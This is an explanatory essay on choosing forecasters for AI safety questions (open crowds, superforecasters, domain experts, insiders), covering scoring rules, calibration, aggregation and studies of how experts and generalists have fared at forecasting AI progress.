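# Who should forecast technical AI safety questions: open crowds, vetted generalists or insiders

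## Kinds of forecaster and how accuracy is scored

On prediction platforms and in tournaments, forecasting means assigning a probability to a future event and scoring it afterwards. Some decisions in AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, depend on such forecasts. Governments, funders and AI companies want to know when a model will reach a dangerous level of ability, whether a method for making models follow their developers' intentions will work, and whether thieves will copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They can ask anyone willing to answer, people with a record of accurate forecasts on other subjects, researchers in the field, or the AI companies' own staff. These groups know different things and have different reasons for answering.

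A forecasting question has a fixed date and a stated rule for deciding the answer. One example is whether OpenAI will publicly declare before 1 January 2028 that one of its models has reached the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or stop. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, a model is Critical for self-improvement if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. The threshold below, High, corresponds to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. OpenAI placed its model GPT-6.2 Astra at High in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI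 Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

An **open crowd** consists of the forecasters on a platform that anyone may join, so its quality depends on who takes part. Its members would bring varied knowledge. One may follow OpenAI's publications closely, another may know how companies word awkward announcements, and a third may remember that deadlines slip.

A **generalist forecaster**, someone chosen for accuracy across many subjects, would probably start from precedent. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February 2026 and declared another, Astra, Critical on 1 September, between six and seven months later. The same gap after November 2026 would end in mid-2027, well before the deadline. A careful generalist would then look for reasons self-improvement might go more slowly than hacking. They would also notice that the 2025 policy requires OpenAI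 to halt development at Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards, which gives the company a reason to delay the announcement. The best-known generalists are the superforecasters. The first were from the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The project gave the title to the top 2% of its participants each season, and its successor company has certified others since.

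A **domain expert** has professional knowledge of the subject and works from public information. That knowledge helps most in judging how much weight to give evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried about contamination (test material that had leaked into the training data), so it built a new test from 20 more recent flaws. A machine learning expert would have discounted the perfect score at once, while a generalist might not have known to do so.

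An **insider** has non-public information about the answer, or influence over it. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, OpenAI disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, it declared Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026). The staff who ran the evaluations saw the evidence before either post was public. Some insiders also shape the outcome, because an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leaders accept or reject its advice.

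### Skill, knowledge and access

Forecasting skill is the ability to turn evidence into probabilities that score well, and only a track record reveals it. People often infer it from subject knowledge or access to private information, but these are weak evidence of it. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) summarizes earlier research in which education, professional experience and eminence had surprisingly little relation to accuracy.

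Access to inside information can still matter more than forecasting skill on a particular question. *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), by the US think tank IFP, reports that American intelligence called the risk of a Russian invasion of Ukraine "notable" from early December 2021, while users of Metaculus, an open forecasting platform, did not put it above 50% until mid-February.

One person can have any mix of the three, and the mix changes with the question. An OpenAI engineer is an insider on the self-improvement question, but only a domain expert when the same question is about Anthropic, a rival developer. A member of OpenAI's finance team might know when an announcement is due but not what the evaluations measure.

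### Resolution

Resolution is the official decision on how a forecasting question came out. It is a problem for technical AI questions because what the resolution rule covers can differ from what people care about.

In January 2025, six forecasters had answered Metaculus' question *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, which asked whether OpenAI would report a "pre-mitigation" score of High or above for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk by the end of that year. Their combined estimate was 27%. In April OpenAI rewrote its framework to track biological and chemical risk together and moved nuclear and radiological risk to a separate research category. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* records that in July the company decided to treat a new product as High for biology and chemistry. It is open to interpretation whether treating a product as High counts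 as reporting a score of High, and whether two of the four kinds of risk are enough. The six forecasters were therefore predicting how a resolver would interpret the question as well as how the technology would progress.

A still-open question about Anthropic has the same gap. In *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, gives a 78% chance that before 21 May 2027 the company will formally state that a model has crossed one of its next-tier thresholds, or will activate the matching safeguards. FutureSearch reports that Anthropic had already stated in a November 2026 securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. FutureSearch does not count that filing because it named no model and was based on expected progress.

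Better question wording helps, but it can take a great deal of effort. Sempere reports in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that a fellow forecaster knew of at least five working definitions of "human-level AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Unless someone puts that effort into the definition, forecasters have to accept that they are answering slightly different questions.

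### The Brier score and the log score

Once a question resolves, a scoring rule turns each forecast into a number. Let *p* be the probability the forecaster gave to the event, and let *o* be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not.

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Log score = ln(*p*) if the event happened, ln(1 − *p*) if it did not

The Brier score runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The log score is 0 for a perfect forecast and negative otherwise, so closer to 0 is better. Suppose two people forecast the OpenAI question, one at 70% and one at 95%, and the deadline passes with no declaration. Their Brier scores are 0.70² = 0.49 and 0.95² = 0.90, and their log scores are ln(0.30) = −1.20 and ln(0.05) = −3.00.

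| Forecast | Brier, event fails | Log, event fails | Brier, event happens | Log, event happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 | 0.25 | −0.69 |
| 70% | 0.49 | −1.20 | 0.09 | −0.36 |
| 95% | 0.90 | −3.00 | 0.003 | −0.05 |

Some studies, including work by Atanasov and colleagues, use an older version of the Brier score that adds the squared errors for both outcomes and runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, a 70% forecast scores 0.98 if the event doesn't happen, so scores from different studies are directly comparable only if they use the same scale.

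Both rules are "proper", which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of an improper rule that awards the probability placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, someone who believes a fair die has about a 17% chance of landing on six expects 0.80 points for answering 5% and only 0.72 for answering 17%. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who believes *q* and reports *p* has an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)². The forecaster controls only the second term, which is smallest when *p* = *q*.

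The Brier and log scores differ most in how they treat confident errors. For an event that doesn't happen, a forecast of 99.9% instead of 99% barely changes the Brier score, from 0.98 to 0.998, but lowers the log score from −4.6 to −6.9. A wrong forecast of 100% gets a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts forecasts on yes-or-no questions to between 0.1% and 99.9%. Metaculus prefers the log score because it wants to forecast rare, consequential events.

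Such rare events are the ones that matter in AI safety, and they make track records misleading. Sempere imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance of occurring each year. Forecasters who say roughly 0% will have the better record every year until it happens. If it happens in year 50, the Brier totals barely differ, at 0.98 for the forecasters who said 2% and 1.00 for those who said 0%. Under the log score, if the 0% forecasts are entered as 0.1%, the lowest probability allowed, the totals are −4.9 and −7.0.

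### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events occur, so that about 70% of the events they put at 70% happen. A forecaster can be calibrated without distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones. Suppose 20 of 100 threshold questions resolve yes. A forecaster who answers 20% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.16. Another forecaster says 80% on 20 of the questions, 16 of which resolve yes, and 5% on the other 80, four of which resolve yes. This forecaster is just as well calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.07. The Brier and log scores reward both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones.

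### Why one outcome says little, and what makes a comparison fair

If the true chance was 70% in the earlier example of forecasters at 70% and 95%, the overconfident forecaster gets the better score whenever the event happens, which is seven times in ten. Over ten independent questions like this, the overconfident forecaster has the better average Brier score about 15% of the time, and over fifty questions about 2% of the time. Few people have forecast fifty resolved questions on dangerous capabilities, and questions about the same company or model tend to have correlated outcomes, so fifty of them provide less information than fifty unrelated ones. Metaculus gives less weight in its tournaments to questions that overlap heavily with others.

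Comparing two groups requires a decent number of questions, and both groups must have answered the same ones at the same time. If the questions differ, the averages mostly reflect which group had the harder list. Timing matters too. For example, Astra's cybersecurity rating was far easier to forecast on 20 August 2026, after OpenAI had published its preliminary evidence, than on 1 July. IFP found that studies of forecasting often fail to control for these things, or for crowd size and how often members updated their forecasts.

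Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, multiplied by 100, so the Peer scores on any question add up to zero. Metaculus also averages each person's score over the whole life of a question, which credits people who were right early. Its "spot" score, which counts only the forecast standing at one chosen moment, is more useful for a clean comparison between groups.

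### Aggregation, markets and polls

Aggregation means combining many forecasts into one. Atanasov and colleagues explain that it works because people hold different information and their errors partly cancel out. Errors cancel less when everyone makes the same mistake. Metaculus publishes a time-weighted median of its users' forecasts, the Community Prediction, which is more accurate than most of the individuals in it. On many tournament questions, the platform hides this figure for an opening period so that people cannot copy it.

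A plain average can also be too close to 50%. Suppose three people start at 50%, each finds a different piece of evidence, and each arrives at 70%. Someone who had seen all three pieces would be at about 93%. If the three had all read the same blog post, 70% would be right. Statisticians therefore often move an average toward 0% or 100%, which is called extremizing. The less evidence the forecasters share, the further the average should move. Combining forecasts differently can also distort comparisons between groups. IFP traced a famous claim that skilled amateurs beat US intelligence analysts by about 30% to a study that had combined the two groups' forecasts in different ways. When both groups' forecasts were combined the same way, the gap was 10% and not statistically significant.

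Prediction markets and prediction polls are the two main systems for gathering and combining forecasts. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract that pays $1 sells for $0.30, the market's probability is about 30%. In a prediction poll, people state probabilities directly, and someone has to choose a formula to combine them. Poll forecasters later receive accuracy scores, while market traders are ranked by earnings, which one large lucky bet can dominate.

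*Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* reports a randomized test of prediction markets and polls on 261 events, with more than 2,400 participants. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the poll forecasts. Polls of people working in teams beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was largest early in long-running questions, the stage many AI safety questions are in. The tournament covered geopolitics, though, so the result may not carry over to AI safety.

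Five organizations come up repeatedly in this field:

- Metaculus runs an open prediction poll on science, technology and world events.
- Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, sells forecasts by superforecasters and runs a public site that anyone may join.
- The Forecasting Research Institute is a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods and has run a tournament on existential risks, including those from AI.
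- Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade with cryptocurrency.
- Kalshi is a prediction market that operates as an exchange under US federal commodities regulators.

Questions on open platforms can attract few forecasters. Metaculus' *When will Anthropic first report that an AI system reached or surpassed* (2025), which concerns a stated level of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, opened in June 2025. Its estimated date, 16 October 2027, came from three forecasters.

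## When subject experts beat skilled generalists

Much of the doubt about expert forecasters goes back to *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) by Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who later co-led the Good Judgment Project. Tetlock checked political specialists' predictions against events. According to IFP's summary of the book, the specialists were not much better than random guessing at predicting events in their own regions, and no better than "dilettantes" forecasting outside their field. Statistical models did better than the people he sampled. Tetlock also found that people who drew on many theories and sources consistently beat people who relied on one.

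*Expert Political Judgment* (2005) can't show that generalist forecasters beat experts, although people often cite it as proof. When it came out, nobody had yet identified amateurs with a record of accuracy. Later studies have only partly filled this gap. Most compare experts with the general public or with statistical models, and few give experts and proven generalists the same questions.

### Experts against the public

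Experts usually beat ordinary members of the public. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) compared predictions that 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public made in April 2020 about four figures for the end of that year. The experts, recruited on social media, were mostly statisticians, disease modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists. The table gives the median answers. The "numerate public" is the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test.

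| Prediction for end of 2020 | Experts | Numerate public | All public | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million (estimate) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.6 (estimate) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 (estimate) |

The experts' lead was modest on deaths, which the news reported every day. It was much larger on infections and fatality rates, probably because those answers required knowing how many infections testing was missing. The experts were also overconfident. Each person gave four ranges that they thought each had a 75% chance of containing the true figure, so about three should have contained it. On average, 1.8 of the experts' ranges did, compared with 0.7 for the numerate public.

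In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academics and non-experts to forecast how hard people would work at a task under 15 combinations of pay and psychological motivation. The academics' average forecast was close to the actual results and beat 96% of the individual forecasts. Academics' accuracy was unrelated to their citations, rank, field or experience of the setting. The academics were more accurate than the non-experts overall, but no better at ranking the 15 combinations by effort.

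Grewenig, Gründler and colleagues (2026), in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy*, found something similar in Germany. They asked 127 economics professors and about 6,200 adults to predict the results of a survey experiment on school spending. In the group that received no information about current spending, 77% wanted spending to increase. The professors' average prediction was 65%, and the public's was 47%. Professors who specialized in the economics of education were about as accurate as the other professors. They also told about 1,000 members of the public that 78% had supported more spending in a similar 2019 survey, which was almost the right answer. This group's average prediction was still only 53%.

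In both studies, academic economists forecast more accurately, but those who specialized in the relevant topic did no better than other academic economists. This weakens the case for picking forecasters by how closely their CVs match the question. Grewenig and colleagues think the professors' advantage came from general forecasting skill. When they asked people how they had reached their answers, 57% of the public described intuition or gut feeling, while 48% of the professors described reasoning from the set-up to a conclusion.

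### Experts against proven generalists

The case for skilled generalists rests mainly on the Good Judgment Project, which grouped each year's superforecasters into teams for the next year. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, compared these teams with other participants on 140 yes-or-no questions, using the forecasts in place 30 days before each question resolved. The superforecasters' average Brier score was 0.08, compared with 0.14 for ordinary teams trained in probability and 0.19 for untrained individuals. About a fifth of the questions ended in a change from the status quo, so answering 20% every time would have scored 0.16, better than the untrained individuals.

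The gap between superforecasters and the tournament's other participants is too large and persistent to be luck, though some of it may come from having good teammates. It doesn't show how superforecasters compare with subject experts, because the other participants were volunteers, not specialists. The tournament's sponsor also wanted to measure general ability with as little help as possible from specialized knowledge, so it asked about topics as varied as bond yields, the Syrian civil war, Arctic sea ice and Ebola. No specialist could expect to do well on all of them.

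*Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities and Misha_Yagudin, 2022) is the most careful attempt to find direct comparisons. Those are the forum names of Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run the consultancy Arb Research and also wrote the IFP article, so the two sources aren't independent. They were 99% confident that skilled forecasters beat the public and 95% confident that they beat simple models, but they were not as confident that skilled forecasters beat experts. Few studies had compared the two, and in several of those the experts had goals besides accuracy or were too few to produce a good combined forecast. In the best study they found, forecasters and health professionals performed about equally. Only one study, an unpublished extension of a disease forecasting project, compared a crowd of forecasters with a crowd of experts, and the forecasters were about 3%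 better.

*Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* (Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2021) describes the original project, in which the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the forecasting company Hypermind collected forecasts from 562 volunteers on 61 questions about 19 diseases between January 2019 and March 2020. Just over half of the volunteers were public health professionals, and another 15% worked in other health fields. Hypermind also invited people with good records in its markets on politics and business. Of the 132 who took part, only 11 had any health background.

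The skilled forecasters made up under a quarter of the participants and took five of the top ten places. People with health backgrounds made up 69% and took seven. Two of the ten belonged to both groups. The winner was one of only five people who were both skilled forecasters and public health professionals.

The 3% figure deserves little weight. IFP says the comparison covers 217 forecasting problems, but these are the possible answers to only 61 questions. Many of the later questions were about COVID-19, so there were even fewer independent outcomes. The experts had also volunteered for a forecasting contest, which probably made them better forecasters than their colleagues, and IFP notes that this could hide a larger advantage for generalists. In its article, written a year after the review, IFP suspects that the best forecasters have an advantage of 10% or more over experts with no training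 in probability. It also mentions that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting American COVID-19 cases and deaths.

Averaging mattered far more in the disease project. On the 54 questions that the Hypermind forecasters could answer from the start, the typical participant did no better than someone who gave every possible answer the same probability. A plain average of everyone's forecasts had an error score 29% lower than the average participant's, and only six individuals beat it. Nobody beat the final version of the average, which gave more weight to people who had good records and updated often, used only recent forecasts, and then extremized the result.

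Good Judgment objected to how the review framed the choice. Its chief executive, Warren Hatch, commented that most of the research cited didn't include superforecasters, and that "it isn't a matter of Superforecasters vs experts". He recommended using both as much as possible. The company has a commercial interest in that answer, but it has some independent support.

Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2024), in *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK*, ran a public contest over 13 weeks in 2021 in which people predicted weekly cases and deaths. Of the 90 participants, 21 said they had professional experience in disease modelling or a related field. The combined crowd's two-week-ahead forecasts of both cases and deaths were more accurate than those of the experts alone or the non-experts alone, on both scoring scales the researchers used. The experts' errors were 3% to 29% larger than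 the combined crowd's, and the non-experts' were 6% to 14% larger. The experts were slightly more accurate than the non-experts on cases, but on deaths the order depended on the scoring scale. This evidence is thin because the typical participant submitted only one forecast, and the combined crowd had the advantage of being larger.

### Bias, information and noise

A model that splits forecast error into parts makes these results easier to interpret. Satopää and colleagues explain theirs with the example of forecasting whether a fair coin tossed twice will land heads both times, which has a probability of 25%.

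- Someone who sees the first toss will say 50% after a head and 0% after a tail. Their forecasts vary because they know something relevant, and this is **information**.
- Someone who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will say 36%. They are too high in a predictable direction, and this is **bias**.
- Someone who sees the result of an unrelated toss, and mistakes it for the first one, will also say 50% or 0%. Their forecasts vary as much as the informed person's, but the variation has nothing to do with the outcome. This is **noise**.

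The formal version adds up all the evidence for and against an event into one quantity, *Z\**, with a variance of 1. The event happens if *Z\** is above zero. Each forecaster forms an impression of *Z\**, called *Z*, from the evidence they have seen.

Bias = mean of *Z* − mean of *Z\**

Information = covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

Noise = variance of *Z* − covariance of *Z* and *Z\**

Information runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means the forecaster knows everything relevant. Noise has no upper limit. In the model, forecasters don't notice their own bias and noise, so they turn their impressions into probabilities as if those impressions contained neither.

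When Satopää and colleagues fitted the model to the tournament data, noise was the largest source of error. Removing all of it would have cut ordinary participants' Brier scores by about half. Removing bias would have cut them by about a quarter, as would supplying all the missing information. Superforecasters had less than half the noise of trained teams (0.28 against 0.65) and more information (0.60 against 0.44). They still showed some bias, pushing some forecasts too close to zero in roughly the last ten days before a question closed. The researchers suspect the superforecasters were trying to win the tournament by collecting tiny gains on events that almost never happened.

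Satopää and colleagues' formula shows how an expert could know more than a generalist and still score worse, though their study did not compare the two. In a hypothetical example, each event has a 50% chance and nobody is biased. Each expert has an information value of 0.50 and noise of 1.00, about that of an untrained individual in the tournament. Each generalist has less information, 0.35, and much less noise, 0.30. The table shows the expected Brier score of one person, and of groups whose members share the same information, have independent noise and average their impressions.

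| People averaged | Experts | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.270 | 0.234 |
| 2 | 0.232 | 0.216 |
| 4 | 0.205 | 0.205 |
| Very many | 0.167 | 0.193 |

The single expert scores worse than the 0.25 that someone would get by always answering 50%. Four experts match four generalists, and a large panel of experts is clearly ahead. The values are invented, so four is not a general threshold. Asking one expert is often a bad way to use expertise, even when that expert knows more than anyone else available.

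*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, by Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, also found that simple averaging improved real forecasts almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging does little to correct a bias that everyone shares. The British experts' median prediction of COVID-19 deaths was less than half the true number, so averaging more of their predictions would not have fixed the error.

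There are reasons to expect experts with no forecasting training to be noisier than other people, although it isn't obvious that experts in general are. They may have good hunches but little practice in turning "very likely" into a number, and few people ever score their predictions. They also see much more evidence, some of which will turn out not to matter. Their position can bias them as well. IFP gives the example of departments that fund science, which face pressure to present a rosy picture of the projects they have backed.

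Ebola forecasts from the Democratic Republic of the Congo show that experts can have a lot of information without it making them more accurate. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* (Munday, Rosello and colleagues, 2025) compared the forecasts of 15 experts with those of two models that used only past cases, population and the location of health zones. The experts gave their forecasts in monthly rounds of interviews between November 2019 and March 2020. Most worked for the World Health Organization or the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine, and in about half of the 40 interviews the expert was in the outbreak area or had been there in the previous two weeks. Each expert gave the probability that cases in a given health zone would reach each of four thresholds in the coming month: 2, 6, 10 and 20.

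The experts knew about things the models left out, such as conflict and which areas response teams could reach. Their combined forecast was about as accurate as the models' forecasts, but the experts were more biased at the two-case threshold and tended to be worse at ranking zones by risk. In December they gave the zone of Mandima a 72% chance of two or more cases, and it had none. They rated its risk high again in January, and it still had none. They also gave Beni no chance of reaching 20 cases that month, and it had 22.

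### What favours each group

The model suggests that experts will win when their extra information outweighs any extra noise and bias. That is most likely under three conditions.

The first is that **a technical mechanism decides the answer**. Outsiders can then read everything public and still not know which parts matter. IFP's extreme case is research mathematics, where people without training mostly won't understand the question. The COVID-19 table above supports this, since the experts' lead was largest where people had to reason about how infections turn into deaths. An earlier study by Bosse's team, *Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland*, gives weaker support. A crowd of researchers and volunteers beat the combined statistical models by 11% on cases but was 26% worse on deaths. The team suggested that the models handled the delay between cases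 and deaths better. The British follow-up did not clearly repeat the pattern.

Leech and Yagudin put 40% on expertise possibly bringing significant returns in machine learning, in which case it would be better to recruit machine learning professionals who enjoy forecasting than to rely on generalists. That is fairly low for a claim that many people in the field would consider obvious.

The second condition is **frequent feedback**, because experts can correct their noise and bias only if they find out about them. Sell and colleagues noticed that their forecasters seemed to do better on diseases with reliable, regularly updated official figures, though that may be partly because good data make any forecast easier. Feedback also has to be plentiful. The Ebola experts could see each month's results, but after a few rounds they still overrated Mandima.

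The third is **the lack of a good base rate**, a record of how often similar events have happened. Generalists usually start from one. In the tournament data, most groups of participants predicted change too often, and those who knew that change occurred only about a fifth of the time had a large advantage. When a new disease appears, there is no such record. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 surveys of specialists in disease modelling between February and May 2020, when data were sparse and few computer models were making public predictions. Experts could at least reason from what they knew about transmission.

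Generalists have the advantage when these conditions are reversed. They also have it when the answer depends on several subjects at once, such as law, politics and how long committees take, or when the experts have something to gain from a particular forecast. The same is true when experts are too busy to keep their forecasts up to date. Sell and colleagues point out that public health professionals have the least time for forecasting during an outbreak, when people most want their forecasts.

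### A test for any question

Before choosing forecasters, work through these questions:

1. **Could a clever outsider learn most of what matters in a day or two of reading?** If so, use generalists. If an outsider couldn't tell whether a new result made the event more or less likely, you need experts.
2. **Can you list a decent number of similar past cases?** If so, start from how often the event happened in them and ask generalists to adjust it. If every comparison feels forced, give experts more weight.
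3. **Have these experts made many scored forecasts of this kind?** If so, use the ones with the best records. If not, ask several of them separately and average their answers, because you should expect noise.
4. **Would the experts gain from one answer, or do they all think about the subject in the same way?** If so, add outsiders, because averaging the experts won't remove a shared bias.

The answers will often conflict. Suppose the question is whether a large trial of a new drug will succeed. Researchers have published success rates for each phase of testing, so there is a good base rate. How the drug works is a technical matter, and specialists may wait years to find out whether they were right. A sensible approach would be to start from the published rate and ask several pharmacologists, separately, whether this drug is better or worse than the typical one at that stage.

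Other questions are easier to forecast in parts. One example is whether OpenAI will declare a model Critical for self-improvement before 2028. People who understand AI research are better placed to judge how soon a model will be capable enough, while generalists may well be better at judging how soon the company will announce it.

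## How each group has done at forecasting AI progress

Experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions in 2022, but the gap had closed by 2026. Experts ought to have an advantage because the mechanisms of AI progress are technical and no earlier technology supplies an obvious base rate. Both groups have mostly expected slower progress than happened, and both have struggled to beat trend extrapolation, which extends the recent rate of change into the future.

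### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In the largest direct comparison, which ran from June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 domain experts to forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. Participants forecast alone, then joined separate online groups of superforecasters or experts. The institute later merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again before everyone submitted a final forecast. It rewarded both accuracy and persuasive argument, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

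By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields had almost identical accuracy. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not statistically significant. Educated members of the public did much worse, and a typical one would have ranked around the 3rd percentile of the participants.

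On AI, though, the experts were clearly ahead. Three of the questions were about benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level) and QuALITY (comprehension of long passages). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. The table shows the probability each group gave to what happened.

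| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' Brier score is (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84 and the superforecasters' is (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Both are close to the worst possible score of 1, so the groups look about equally bad on this measure. Their log scores are ln(0.086) = −2.45 and ln(0.023) = −3.77, a difference of 1.32, or ln(3.7). The experts gave the actual outcome 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did, so someone who began with no preference between the two forecasts should now favour the experts' by 3.7 to 1.

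Multiplying all four ratios gives about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this assumes the four outcomes were independent. They all depended on how fast language models improved, so together they probably provide only as much evidence as one or two independent questions, which isn't enough to settle much.

Superforecasters predicted less progress than experts in both AI and climate technology. This made their forecasts less accurate on AI but more accurate on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. The median expert thought hydrogen from renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster said $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the actual amount was 0.01 million.

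Individual participants did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between the best and worst groups, but there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule and none that they beat the trend rule.

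The correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero, so accuracy did not show whose views on human extinction to trust, as the institute had hoped it would. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

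### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts

Forecasters had underestimated progress on MATH before the tournament. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor whose research group created the benchmark, commissioned forecasts through Hypermind. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on each of four benchmarks by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Steinhardt (2022) compared the first year's forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

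The best system in 2021 solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual figure was 50.3%. MMLU scores also rose faster than they expected, to about 68% instead of 57%. Progress was slower than forecast on only one of the four benchmarks, which tests whether image classifiers can correctly label deliberately altered pictures.

The MATH result depended on a coincidence, because Minerva, the record-breaking model, came out on the day the forecasts resolved. If it had come out a day later, the best score at resolution would still have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic. In a contest with a handful of questions, one such coincidence can change the outcome.

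Poor incentives don't seem to explain the miss. Each question had only a $5,000 prize pool spread over four years, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express, but forecasters without those handicaps also underestimated progress. Steinhardt had paid Samotsvety, a group with a good record and an interest in AI, about $2,500 to forecast MATH performance in 2026. The 2022 score was already around the 75th percentile of that forecast. Eli Lifland, a forecaster with a strong general record, had published a prediction too, and the true figure was even further outside his range than it was outside Hypermind's. Steinhardt guessed that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse still. At least one person had told his group that MATH was pointless because it was so far beyond what models could do.

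A year later the order of accuracy looked different. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked the open Metaculus crowd roughly level with himself, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and, last, the paid Hypermind forecasters. Hypermind's median forecast for MMLU in 2023 was at one point 72.5%, although Steinhardt had calculated that combining two existing methods would already give about 74%. Hypermind did worse than Metaculus on MMLU even though its final forecast came a month after the Metaculus forecast he used and so drew on more information, but it was closer on MATH.

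That ranking is based on two benchmarks and is less independent than it looks. The tournament had no questions about 2023, so Steinhardt compared its forecasts for 2024 with what Metaculus users were predicting for 2024 by the summer of 2023. Metaculus users gave a 50% chance that the MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile, and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. Each figure should have been near 5% if the group was well calibrated. But because the comparison uses Metaculus forecasts as the standard, it can't show that Metaculus beat the tournament's participants.

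One person who took part in both the tournament and the Hypermind contest commented that Hypermind's traders seemed less informed about AI. If so, the open crowd may have won because the people who forecast AI benchmarks on Metaculus already follow AI. The same commenter had known GPT-4's MMLU result months before the public and did not forecast on that question.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

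In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying a much larger group about AI every month. According to its white paper, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the project, known as LEAP, aims to track what experts and the public believe about AI's capabilities, adoption and effects, and why. It defines experts broadly. For August and September 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks, along with 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. The different types of expert have differed little in their forecasts so far. Of 408 comparisons between them on questions about AI progress, 32 were statistically significant, not many more than chance would produce.

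AI progress has already passed some of LEAP's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* covers a survey that closed on 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best score on the hard version of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. A reader pointed out that the test had only 15 problems, so the model had solved five, each worth almost seven points. The forecast was still too low, but with so few problems, the jump in score makes the improvement look more sudden than it was.

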